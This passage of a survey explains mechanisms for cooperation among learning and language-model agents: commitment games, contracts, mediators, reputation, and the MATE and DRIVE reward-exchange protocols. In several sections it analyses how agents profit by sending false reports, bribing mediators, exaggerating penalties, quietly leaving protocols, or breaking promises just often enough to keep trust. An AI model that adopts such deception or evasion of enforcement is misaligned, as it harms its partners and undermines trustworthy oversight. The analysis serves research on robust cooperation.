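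If both agents make conditional commitments, each commitment refers to the other. Letting programs read each other's code is one way to resolve this circularity. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate, because Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both find the proof even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Neural-network policies are much harder to read than source code because they consist of millions of numbers with no obvious meaning, so Lin and colleagues write policies as source code and use a language model to interpret them.

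### Propose, look, then commit

Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, avoid the circularity by showing agents the whole plan before any of them commits. In their Markov commitment games, each step has three stages:

1. Each agent observes the state and proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
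3. If every agent commits, the environment carries out the plan. If any agent refuses, all of them choose their actions freely.

Each agent learns a proposal policy, a commitment policy and a fallback policy for when the plan fails. Agents don't have to disclose what they would propose in other states.

Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of this game with Prisoner's Dilemma rewards, and that no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for the other. In the proof, each agent proposes cooperation, commits if the other has also proposed it, and defects if the plan fails, so both cooperate and get −1. If one agent proposes defection instead, the other refuses to commit and defects, so the first agent gets −2 at best. An agent that refuses to commit also gets −2 at best, because the other then defects. Changing only the fallback policy makes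 no difference, because the plan goes ahead.

The theorem for formal contracts is stronger, since it shows that every subgame-perfect equilibrium is efficient. Here, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner always proposes defection can't improve on −2 by proposing cooperation. Once both agents have learned which plans to accept, proposing cooperation earns an agent q more on average than proposing defection, where q is the probability that its partner also proposes cooperation. Learning therefore favours cooperation, but only weakly if q starts close to zero.

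### Gradients through another agent's decision

Zhu and colleagues' training method is differentiable commitment learning (DCL). For a given set of proposals, an agent's expected return is

V = P · Q(plan) + (1 − P) · Q(fallback)

where P is the probability that all agents commit, Q(plan) is the agent's return if the environment carries out the plan, and Q(fallback) is its return if the agents act freely.

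An agent's proposal affects V in two ways: it changes the plan, and it changes how likely the others are to accept it. DCL calculates the second effect with the chain rule, multiplying the change in the others' commitment decisions by Q(plan) − Q(fallback). Suppose B has proposed cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If A changes its proposal from defection to cooperation, B switches from refusing to committing, which is worth −1 − (−2) = 1 to A.

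A yes-or-no decision cannot be differentiated, so Zhu and colleagues use a standard approximation, the Gumbel-Softmax distribution. It replaces the decision with a number between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with the policy's parameters.

LIO differentiates through another agent's learning update, whereas DCL differentiates through a decision that the other agent makes in the same step. An agent using DCL therefore doesn't have to wait for the other agent to learn before seeing what its proposal achieved. The basic version of DCL needs access to the other agents' commitment policies. A decentralised version estimates these policies but, like decentralised LIO, relies on information about the other agents' rewards.

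Zhu and colleagues also tested a version that adds a training penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than the fallback. The penalty steers the agents towards plans that everyone might accept, but agents can still refuse.

### Results against contracts and mediators

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, averaged over 10 seeds, DCL agents reached mutual cooperation, for a total reward of −2, although their fallback policies still defected. Independent learners and agents trained with MOCA, the contract-learning method of Christoffersen and colleagues, ended in mutual defection, for a total of −4. Agents that could delegate their moves to a learned mediator came second when the mediator only maximised total reward. When the mediator also had to respect each agent's incentives, training settled on neither cooperation nor defection.

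The MOCA result is weak evidence about contracts in general. Zhu and colleagues explain that MOCA had no specially chosen contract space or hand-crafted rules, and a fine of 1.5 for defecting is known to solve this game.

The second test was a 16-step game on a line of four squares. For each square an agent has moved towards the other's starting point, it gains 1 per step and the other agent loses 2. If both cross to the far end, each gets −3 per step. DCL agents learned to stay at their own ends and got 0, while agents using the other methods failed to cooperate.

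The third game is harder because no plan for a single step benefits both agents. If they choose different actions, one gets 2 and the other −1, and if they choose the same action, both get 0. Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several steps at once, and DCL agents learned to take turns, for an average of 0.5 each per step. Taking turns compensates the agent that gets −1, as a payment would. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* makes the general point that agents can in effect transfer utility by promising future actions.

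Such a promise is as easy to break as a promise of payment unless the commitment covers both turns, because an agent that has just received 2 would do better to refuse the step in which it loses 1. Agents that take turns at the lever in the Escape Room would likewise need a commitment that covers two episodes.

Zhu and colleagues also trained larger groups in a public-goods game, using 5 seeds and the version with the extra penalty. The maximum in the table is calculated on the assumption that the game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and shares the result equally.

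| Agents | Plans accepted | Total reward | Maximum | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1.0 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 | 7 hours |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 | 12 hours |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5.0 | 32 hours |

The agents accept almost every plan, but the larger groups' totals fall well short of the maximum. With five agents, the total matches what four contributors would produce. Each contributor would then gain 0.2 and the fifth agent 1.2, so all five would have reason to accept the plan. Requiring everyone's consent therefore limits free-riding but doesn't rule it out.

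### Contracts between allies

Pairs of agents can also make binding agreements. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues introduced such contracts in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, using a game in which three players start with five chips each. On its turn, a player must give one of its chips to another player or discard it. The player with the most chips at the end wins, and tied winners share a reward of 1.

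If everyone discards, each player gets 1/3. Two players that swap chips can shut out the third and get 1/2 each, but either would gain by accepting a chip and then discarding its own. Independent learners ended up always discarding. A learner started giving chips when another player was replaced with a program that copied the learner's moves, which suggests that the learners could learn to reciprocate with a player that already did so, but couldn't establish reciprocity among themselves.

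At every step, each player can offer a contract that names a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two players' offers match, the environment allows them only the promised actions. Two agents that could use contracts consistently shut out a third that could not. When all three could use them, they competed for partners and their rewards fluctuated. The gains here come entirely from what the excluded player loses, so a builder should check who is outside an agreement before counting it as cooperation.

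Hughes and colleagues then gave agents six steps to do what they had promised, with a penalty of −1 for failing. Only the penalty is binding, since an agent can accept it and break its promise.

These contracts are hard to learn because agents that act at random often break them. If six steps give a player two turns, a player choosing at random among its three moves misses the promised one on both turns 4/9 of the time. It soon learns to avoid the penalty by never signing. To fix this, Hughes and colleagues picked random contracts during training and made each agent offer them with a probability of at least 0.5. This gave the agents practice at keeping contracts, much as MOCA's first stage does. The agents first signed contracts to discard, then discovered the benefit of contracts to give.

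### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it, while the other agents choose their own. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) train the mediator alongside the agents in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The mediator can still act when only some agents take part, unlike the plan in a Markov commitment game.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator learned to cooperate when both agents delegated and to defect for the delegating agent when only one did. This made delegating safe, and the agents delegated about 96% of the time. Without the mediator, they almost never cooperated.

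In larger groups, an agent can have a reason not to delegate to the mediator. Suppose each of three agents can contribute 1 to a pot that the game doubles and shares equally. A mediator that maximises its members' total payoff contributes for them whenever at least two agents have delegated. The third agent then gains 4/3 by staying out and only 1 by joining, so it stays out. The mediator can remove this advantage by contributing only 75% of the time when it has two members, which cuts the outsider's average gain to 1.

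Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev get the mediator to learn this by adding two constraints. Members must do at least as well as they would outside, and outsiders must do no better than they would as members. During training, the weight on each constraint rises while the mediator violates it. The mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time with two members, close to the theoretical 75%. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, rewards were:

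| Agents | No mediator | Mediator maximises members' total | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

The length of the commitment also matters. In a two-step game, cooperation in the first step gave one agent −1 and the other 4, and cooperation in the second gave each 2. Defection gave 0. When agents could decide at each step, the first agent delegated only 1% of the time in the first step. When a single decision covered both steps, it delegated 99% of the time, since cooperating in both gave it a total of 1, more than the 0 from defecting.

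Later work gives mediators other tasks. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the mediator chooses a leader, and agents improve their chance of being chosen by acting more fairly.

### Plans that one agent would refuse

An agent that can refuse won't accept a plan that leaves it worse off. In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011), an agent whose utility would fall from 8 to 5 agrees only if it receives a side payment of more than 3. Christoffersen and colleagues object to the contracts of Hughes and colleagues for the same reason. No agent in Cleanup would consent to a contract that bound it to clean, because other agents get the apples. The designer would also have to program cleaning as a sequence of moves, whereas paying the agent for each piece of waste it removes lets it learn how to clean.

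Taking turns would overcome the first objection if every agent can do both jobs and the commitment lasts long enough. It can't help when the roles are fixed. In Christoffersen and colleagues' traffic game, each step of delay reduces an ambulance's reward by 100 and an ordinary car's by 1. The best plan is for the cars to wait, but they get nothing in return unless the ambulance pays them.

Another of Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev's games shows what agents can lose without payments. Each agent gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. The second agent can also sacrifice itself, which gives the first agent 5 and the second 0. When a mediator always chose the sacrifice, the second agent stopped delegating to it. The constrained mediator chose the sacrifice 40% of the time and mutual cooperation 60%. The second agent then got about 1.2 on average, and both agents kept delegating. Their total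 was about 4.35, and no mediator could exceed 4.5 and still have the second agent delegate. With payments, the first agent could give the second 1.5 for each sacrifice, and the pair would get the full 5. Tewolde and colleagues, who also test mediation between language models, observe that contracts can produce final payoffs outside the range of the original game.

### What holds the agents to the plan

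All these methods assume an enforcer that controls the agents' moves. The environment is the enforcer in Markov commitment games and alliance contracts, while the mediator needs central control of every agent that delegates. Controlling moves is more intrusive than enforcing payments, which may require only access to an account. Agents may also bear a cost each time they make an agreement, and Willis and colleagues note in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) that contracts over actions can impose this cost at every step.

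A right to leave can weaken a commitment. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) studies players who can exit after agreeing to cooperate. Under a flexible rule that tolerates exit, some players commit only to collect the reward for committing. A strict rule prevents this and produces more cooperation, but the flexible rule can give higher total welfare when leaving is beneficial and the budget for rewards is small.

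The enforcer may also have interests of its own. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that a mediator could take bribes to misreport one agent's parameters to another, and that no single agent could prove it. Agents could also send the mediator false information. Cryptographic proofs can show that an agent ran the program it committed to, but in 2023 they made even small neural networks 10 to 20 times slower. Monitoring agents and penalising breaches needs less computation, but it fails when a single breach is worth more than the penalty. The paper cites a $20 million loss of this kind.

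*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) discusses a faster option, the trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. It slows computation by less than 7% on recent Nvidia chips, but researchers have extracted secrets from such areas by observing memory use and timing. Even a perfect proof covers only the computation, so if the plan requires a robot to clean a river, the enforcer still has to make sure that the robot's owner doesn't switch it off.

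## Making payment worthwhile without an enforcer

Two agents with different owners often have no common enforcer. The payer then keeps its promise only if it would lose more by breaking it than it would save. That loss can come from missed future dealings, work the recipient has yet to deliver, other partners who learn of the breach, or a penalty that designers build into training.

### What future dealings are worth

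Economists call an agreement that the parties keep for the sake of their future dealings a relational contract. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, shows that the need for self-enforcement limits how much a payer can credibly promise. In simple form, the condition is

promised bonus ≤ (d/(1 − d)) × joint gain per episode

where d is the discount factor from one episode to the next. The joint gain is what the two parties earn together, minus what they would earn apart. Multiplying it by d/(1 − d) gives the present value of that gain in all later episodes.

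In the Escape Room, the joint gain is 9. If d is 0.5, the payer can credibly promise up to 9. If d is 0.1, it can credibly promise at most 1, which just covers the recipient's penalty for pulling the lever.

The joint gain matters, not just the payer's share, because the parties can also agree a fixed payment that doesn't depend on performance, which lets them divide the gain as they like while keeping the bonus small. In the Escape Room, splitting the gain evenly through a single payment of 5.5 requires a d of at least 0.55. If the payer instead gives 4.4 at the start of each episode and 1.1 after the lever is down, it would save only 1.1 by withholding the bonus and lose 4.5 in every later episode, so a d of about 0.2 is enough.

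The recipient could now take the 4.4 and do nothing, so the payer must also be ready to end the arrangement. A learning recipient gets the 4.4 whether or not it pulls the lever, so only the 1.1 reinforces pulling it.

Levin also finds that when the payer can't observe the recipient's effort directly, the best contract needs only two levels of pay. Future dealings can support only a limited gap between the highest and lowest payments, so it is best to pay the highest amount for work that meets a threshold and the lowest for work that doesn't. A builder can therefore start with one bonus for adequate work instead of a sliding scale.

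All this assumes that both sides know what the relationship is worth. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) studies a payer that alone knows its outside option, meaning what it would get without this recipient. If the payer sets the terms, it gains by understating that option so that the recipient trusts a larger promise, and then breaking the promise. If the recipient sets the terms, the payer gains by overstating the option to get a better deal.

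For example, suppose the Escape Room payer could net 7 per episode by switching to another agent that would pull a lever for it. The payer's gain from continuing with the present recipient then falls from 8 per episode to 1, and the smallest d that supports a payment of 2 rises from 0.2 to about 0.67. A recipient that doesn't know about the other agent would rely on a promise that the payer has good reason to break.

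Other partners can also make a promise safer if they share a record of missed payments. Suppose two recipients each bring a payer 10 per episode, the payer has promised 2 to one and 9 to the other, and d is 0.8. If each recipient reacts only to its own missed payments, the payer gains by withholding the 9, since keeping that promise is worthwhile only when d is at least 0.9. If both stop cooperating when either goes unpaid, withholding the 9 also ends the more valuable relationship. The payer would then save 11 by paying neither recipient but lose 20 in benefits in each later episode, so keeping both promises is worthwhile when d is at least 0.55.

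A builder can combine an enforcer with self-enforcement. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, observes that almost all contracts rely on both. If an enforcer in the Escape Room can guarantee 1 of the promised 2, the payer saves only 1 by withholding the rest. With d = 0.99, paying is then better for the payer if the recipient reacts within 218 episodes, compared with 160 if the whole payment is voluntary.

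### Paying in instalments

A payer also gains less by breaking its promise if it never owes much at one time. Sandholm and Lesser (1995) applied this idea to software agents, which may operate under different laws and can easily vanish, in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*. Their method splits an exchange into parts so that, at every step, both agents gain more by continuing than by leaving with the goods or the money.

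Suppose a recipient can clear ten loads of waste. Each load costs it 1 to clear and is worth 3 to the payer, and the agreed price is 2. If the recipient clears all ten loads before it gets anything, the payer saves 20 by leaving. If the payer settles after every load, it never owes more than 2:

| Loads cleared, last one unpaid | Payer saves by leaving | Payer gives up by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 |
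| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |

The payer has reason to keep paying at first, but not after the final load. A recipient that foresees this won't clear the tenth and last load. That makes the ninth the last, so by the same reasoning the recipient won't clear it either, or any load before it. Instalments therefore work only if the payer has some other reason to make the final payment.

Sandholm and Lesser also analyse exchanges in which an agent's conduct affects its future contracts, where a small loss of future business can be reason enough to pay. If leaving would cost this payer at least 2 in future business, it does best to complete the exchange. Without instalments, the loss would have to be at least 20. The agents can reduce the required loss further by shifting part of the last payment to earlier ones. If the payer pays 2.1 for each of the first nine loads and 1.1 for the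 last, a loss of 1.1 in future business is enough, and the recipient still gains by clearing every load.

Hiding the number of loads also works. The payer gains 1 from each completed trade and saves 2 by leaving without paying, so it should keep paying if the chance of another load is always at least two in three.

Instalments also suit payers that count only one episode's rewards. If the recipient stops work after a missed payment, skipping the first payment gets the payer 3 for the episode instead of 10, but skipping only the last gets it 12. If every episode has exactly ten loads, training will teach the payer to skip the last payment, and may then teach the recipient to stop after nine loads.

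Some work is hard to divide. Pulling a lever halfway doesn't open a door, and a half-built bridge is worth almost nothing to the payer. Sandholm and Lesser give a fast algorithm for finding a safe sequence of deliveries, if one exists, when the parts are independent of each other. When the value of one part depends on which others have arrived, no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, so the search can become impractical as the number of parts grows.

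### What reputation can support

A payer that deals with each recipient only once has no relationship to lose, but later recipients may see its record. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, analyses a patient player that meets a new partner in every round. Earlier reputation models usually included some players that keep their word regardless of incentives, whereas in Pei's model every player gains by betraying a partner that trusts it. The model therefore suits self-interested payers well.

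Translated into payments, the game works as follows. The recipient decides whether to help, and the payer then decides whether to pay. Help is worth 1 to the payer, and paying costs it θ, an amount between 0 and 1 that only the payer knows. The recipient gains g if it gets paid and loses l if it doesn't, so it helps only if the probability of payment is at least

m = l/(g + l)

The Escape Room with a payment of 2 fits this model. The recipient gains 1 or loses 1, so m is 1/2. The payment costs the payer a fifth of its benefit, so θ is 0.2.

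If the payer could bind itself in advance, it would pay just often enough to keep the recipient helping, and would earn 1 − mθ. Without that ability, the most that a patient payer can earn in any equilibrium is

(1 − mθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − mθ₁)

where θ₁ is the lowest cost that recipients consider possible. With m = 1/2 and possible costs of 0.2 and 0.6, the results are:

| Cost of paying | Recipients know the cost | Payer alone knows the cost | Payer can bind itself |
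|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The higher-cost payer gains because recipients may mistake it for the lower-cost one. It builds trust by paying, uses up some of that trust by withholding payment, and then rebuilds it. Pei shows that in the payer's best equilibria, every type except those with the lowest and highest costs ends up paying in a fixed proportion, m, of the rounds in which it receives help. In this example, a payer with an intermediate cost would therefore break half its promises.

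A payer can therefore keep a good reputation while withholding many promised payments. If a builder publishes the share of promises each payer has kept, a patient payer has reason to keep its share just above the level at which recipients stop helping. Reputation may also fail to produce any cooperation. Pei's model has equilibria in which no recipient ever helps and the payer earns nothing.

The model also assumes that recipients see the outcome of every past round and know whose record they are looking at. In the Harvest experiments of Lupu and Precup, agents couldn't tell one another apart, so none could have a reputation.

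### Answering each payment with another

In all of these arrangements, recipients have to react to a missed payment, and learning agents often react slowly. Some researchers therefore build a reaction into the rewards themselves. The method of Phan and colleagues, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), adds two rounds of messages to every step of the game:

1. Each agent checks whether its situation has got better or at least no worse. It compares its estimated return before the step with the reward it has just received plus its estimated return from here on.
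2. If the check succeeds, the agent sends a token worth x to each of its neighbours, as thanks. Phan and colleagues call this a request.
3. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and makes the same check. It answers with +x if the check succeeds and with −x if it doesn't.

An agent then learns from the reward

r + max(requests received) + min(responses received)

where r is its reward from the game. Because of the maximum, several requests are worth no more than one, so an agent can't profit by collecting thanks from a crowd. Because of the minimum, a single rejection outweighs any number of acceptances. Phan and colleagues chose this rule so that a satisfied majority could not outvote one agent that was doing badly.

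A payoff table that Altmann and colleagues derived for MATE shows the effect on the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the standard rewards and x = 1, it becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| **Defect** | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |

An agent that defects on a cooperator is better off, so it sends the cooperator a token of thanks. The token raises the cooperator's reward from −3 to −2. That is still bad, so the cooperator rejects the token, which lowers the defector's reward from 0 to −1. Cooperating is now clearly better against a cooperator and no worse against a defector.

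MATE's tokens act as incentives but take nothing from the sender, so the sender lacks the usual motive to withhold them. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the method changes the game by adding reward to it. Its weak point is that an agent has to accept a penalty from a partner that cannot impose one.

### Agreeing on the size of the token

The value of x needed depends on the game. Altmann and colleagues show that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE makes cooperation worthwhile only if x is at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. With the standard rewards, x must be at least 1.

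Tokens can also be too large. In the Coin Game with four agents, Phan and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 4, and only a value of 1 produced a high level of cooperation. With larger tokens, one agent often "bribed" the others to stay away while it took the coins. In Harvest with 12 agents, values from 0.5 to 2 all worked well, but at 4 most agents neglected the apples because they earned more by staying idle and exchanging tokens as thanks.

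In *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024), the agents set the token's value themselves. Each agent adjusts its proposed value as its estimated returns change, and the agents then average their proposals. To keep its proposal private, an agent splits the number into random-looking shares, keeps one and sends one to each neighbour. Each agent then adds up the shares it holds and publishes only the sum, and everyone can calculate the average from these sums.

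Agreeing on a common token value matters because unequal values give one agent more influence than the other. In the two-agent Coin Game, Altmann, Winter and colleagues found that cooperation was highest when both agents used a token value of 1 or both used 2. It was lower when one used 1 and the other used 2, and it fell further as the gap widened.

A common value also stops an agent from quietly sending smaller tokens than its partners. But an agent can still propose a false number. If three agents propose 1 and a fourth proposes 4, the average rises to 1.75, and because the shares are private, the other agents can't tell who caused the rise. Altmann, Winter and colleagues leave to future work tests with defecting agents and with unreliable connections.

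### When one agent leaves the protocol

Phan and colleagues did test MATE with an agent that breaks the rules. They replaced one agent with a version that avoids penalties in one of three ways:

- It leaves completely, exchanging no tokens and learning only from the game's own rewards.
- It sends no requests, so nobody can reject them, but it still receives and answers requests from others.
- It sends requests but ignores the responses.

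In the four-agent Coin Game, each change reduced the group's total reward, and leaving completely reduced it most, but the group still did better than agents without any incentives. Ignoring the responses reduced the reward less than sending no requests did, which Phan and colleagues take as a sign that the opening token of thanks matters in itself.

In 12-agent Harvest, none of the changes made a noticeable difference. Phan and colleagues attribute this to communication range. Agents in Harvest exchange tokens only with those they can see, whereas every agent in the Coin Game communicates with all the others. Group size probably contributed too, since the rule-breaker was one of twelve agents in Harvest and one of four in the Coin Game.

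These tests show how well a group copes with a rule-breaker, which is useful for anyone running a large system with a few faulty agents. They don't show whether an agent gains by breaking the rules, because the researchers fixed the deviation in advance instead of letting an agent learn to choose it, and the results describe the group as a whole rather than the deviating agent's earnings.

MATE also tolerated some lost messages when Phan and colleagues tested it with unreliable communication. In Harvest, agents cooperated almost as well as before at failure rates up to 40%, but did much worse at 80%. In the Coin Game, cooperation began to fall when the failure rate reached 10%, but even at 80%, agents of the matching colour collected at least half of the coins on average.

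That last result is surprising, because a request and its response involve four steps, any of which can fail. If each step fails 80% of the time, only one exchange in 625 would be complete, while one request in 25 would still arrive. Most of the remaining cooperation must therefore come from the requests, or from very rare rejections, rather than from a dependable threat of punishment.

### Exchanging differences in reward

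Altmann and colleagues' replacement for fixed tokens is called Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE). An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its current reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference. Agent i then learns from

rᵢ − minⱼ(ūᵢ − rⱼ) + minⱼ(ūⱼ − rᵢ)

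where rᵢ is its reward from the game and ūᵢ is its average. The first minimum covers the requests that agent i has received, and the second covers the replies to its own request. Either term is zero if there were no such messages.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula makes the defector and its victim trade places. Suppose agent A keeps defecting while B cooperates. A gets 0 and reports it. B's average is −3, so it replies with −3 − 0 = −3. A's reward falls to −3 and B's rises to 0. When both agents do the same thing, their rewards are equal and nothing changes. The full table is:

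| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | 0, −3 |
| **Defect** | −3, 0 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating now earns 2 more than defecting, whatever the other agent does. Altmann and colleagues prove that the same exchange makes cooperation the best choice in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating earns R instead of S against a cooperator and T instead of P against a defector, and the game's definition requires R > S and T > P. These differences scale with the game's rewards, so the designer doesn't have to choose a token value.

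Unlike MATE, DRIVE takes the victim's compensation from the defector when there are two agents, so no new reward enters the game.

The proof assumes that A has been defecting long enough for B's average to drop to −3. The penalty for a single defection is much smaller. A defector that reports its reward truthfully ends up with its partner's average, whatever it gained from the game. If the two have cooperated for 99 rounds and A defects in the hundredth, B's average is −1.02, so A gets −1.02 instead of −1. A also receives small penalties in later rounds while B's average recovers. Altmann and colleagues use averages so that one unlucky step doesn't trigger a large transfer, which also means that a payer isn't severely punished for an accidental lapse while exploring.

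### False and missing messages

DRIVE depends on agents reporting their own gains. In an appendix, Altmann and colleagues work out what a defector and its victim get in the Prisoner's Dilemma when one of them doesn't follow the protocol. The figures below use the standard rewards:

| Behaviour | Defector | Cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the protocol | −3 | 0 |
| Defector sends no request | 0 | −3 |
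| Cooperator sends no reply | 0 | −3 |
| Nobody sends anything | 0 | −3 |

A defector can therefore escape the penalty by not disclosing its reward. In this game, DRIVE leaves the reward for mutual cooperation at −1, so an agent that sends no requests and defects on a cooperator gets 1 more than it would by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gains no stable advantage because it gives up the benefits of the exchange, but the exchange has no such benefits in this game.

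The victim has no reason to withhold its reply but does have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose both agents cooperate and A reports its reward of −1. An honest B would reply with 0. If B replies with −5 instead, the formula gives B a reward of 4 and A −6. A can protect itself by sending no more requests, but B then has no way to penalise it for defecting. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that false replies can impose unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation.

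Larger groups are less fragile because a single honest victim can penalise a defector that reports its reward. Every agent therefore needs at least one honest neighbour. In a group where everyone can communicate, two honest agents are enough, one to send the request and one to reply.

In sparser networks, it also matters where the honest agents are. In a ring of 12 agents, each communicating with the two beside it, four evenly spaced honest agents can hold the other eight to account, but those four have no honest neighbours to do the same for them. Covering all twelve takes six honest agents in the right places. If the six are all next to each other, four agents on the far side of the ring have no honest neighbour.

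These results come from calculation, not training runs, and apply only to agents that report their gains. Altmann and colleagues concede that no method based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never sends a request.

### Punishing through ordinary actions

An agent can't ignore a penalty that reaches it through the game itself. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) uses this fact. It describes an agent called a Reciprocator, which keeps a running balance of how much another agent has raised or lowered its expected return compared with a baseline. During training, the Reciprocator receives an extra reward of

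B × I

where B is the balance up to the previous step and I is the effect of its current action on the other agent's expected return. If the other agent has been helpful, B is positive and the Reciprocator earns more by helping in return. If the other agent has done harm, B is negative and the Reciprocator earns more by harming it.

Suppose an Escape Room payer has skipped some payments and its balance with a Reciprocator is −2. If pulling the lever would raise the payer's expected return by 5, the Reciprocator's training reward for pulling it falls by 10. The Reciprocator then has a strong reason not to pull the lever, so the door stays closed to the payer. For this to work, the payer only has to learn from its own rewards, not exchange tokens or report anything.

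The extra reward also makes the threat of retaliation credible. A recipient trained only on the game's reward might keep helping an unreliable payer as long as it gained a little by doing so, but a Reciprocator would not. The designer has in effect committed the recipient to retaliate, at the risk of losing some profitable exchanges. Since the retaliation is meant to influence what the payer learns, the payer needs enough time to connect it with its own behaviour.

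Researchers have also studied sanctions in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances but the rules don't enforce their agreements. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) trained agents to agree on future moves, using predictions of how the game would develop to find deals worth making. *AI designed to communicate and cooperate in Diplomacy board game* reports that these agents outperformed others that could not negotiate.

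The researchers then examined several kinds of agent that broke agreements, and made other agents inclined to sanction them. According to Nature Asia, the sanctions drastically reduced the advantage of breaking an agreement. Communication became mostly honest, even under conditions that had at first favoured breaking agreements. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) likewise conclude in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* that sanctioning broken promises helps keep agents honest.

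This is good evidence that punishment by other players can replace an enforcer. However, the Diplomacy agents broke promises about moves, not payments, and the punishers were inclined to punish from the start. Punishers that learn may leave the punishing to others, free-riding like the payers that Dong and colleagues studied. A builder who relies on punishment therefore has to check that the punishers would keep punishing if they also learned from their own rewards.

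### Whether an agent would stay in the protocol

MATE and DRIVE make cooperation worthwhile for an agent that runs the protocol and learns from the rewards the protocol produces. Neither paper shows that a self-interested owner would want its agent to do so. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose partner still cooperates can stay in the protocol and cooperate, or leave it completely and defect. The table compares these two options. The "training reward" includes tokens and transfers, and the "game reward" doesn't.

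| Method | Option | Training reward | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, x = 1 | Stay and cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| | Leave and defect | 0 | 0 |
| DRIVE | Stay and cooperate | −1 | −1 |
| | Leave and defect | 0 | 0 |

Under MATE, an agent that values tokens as much as any other reward does better by staying than by leaving. But if the game's rewards stand for money and the tokens exist only in the training program, the agent's owner earns 1 more per round by deleting the tokens from its rewards. Under DRIVE, both the owner and the agent gain by leaving.

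Neither method is therefore self-enforcing on its own. Both work as designed when one developer trains all the agents, but that developer could also make the payments binding. When the agents have separate owners, an agent has a lasting reason to stay only if its partners stop cooperating once it leaves. Mutual defection would then cut its game reward to −2. With d at 0.99 and one round per episode, leaving is unprofitable if the partners react within 68 episodes. Ordinary learners may take longer, so a builder could let the agents' policies observe whether each partner is still exchanging messages and train them to stop cooperating with any that isn't.

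A builder can test this by extending Phan and colleagues' experiment so that one agent learns whether to follow the protocol and is rewarded only for what it earns in the game. The builder can then compare that agent's long-run earnings with those of an agent that always complies. If the learning agent leaves the protocol and earns more that way, the protocol needs an enforcer or partners that react faster.

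## Testing language-model agents that pay each other

An agent built on a large language model can promise a payment in words, and it can read an unfamiliar contract and act on it immediately, whereas an agent trained from scratch needs many episodes to learn what an offer is worth. In most tests of language-model agents, a program describes the game and its history in text, and the model replies with a move. The model's parameters stay fixed, so apart from some randomness, its behaviour changes only when the text does.

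In these tests, no learning update pushes the payer towards keeping its reward, so whether it pays or withholds depends on its developer's earlier training and on the prompt. Tewolde and colleagues tell each model to maximise its own points. Wyse and colleagues go further and tell each player that it is selfish and should cooperate only if it strictly benefits. The recipient's learning lag becomes the number of missed payments the recipient has to read about before it stops cooperating, which may be only one.

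### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

The *CoopEval* benchmark of Tewolde and colleagues compares several ways of supporting cooperation in four social dilemmas:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. An agent that defects on a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0.
- In a public-goods game, each of three players keeps 1 or contributes it. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and shares them equally.
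- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
- In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, and the partner decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. A partner that receives the investment and keeps everything gets 20, and the investor gets 0.

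The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which entered twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They played in every possible combination three times.

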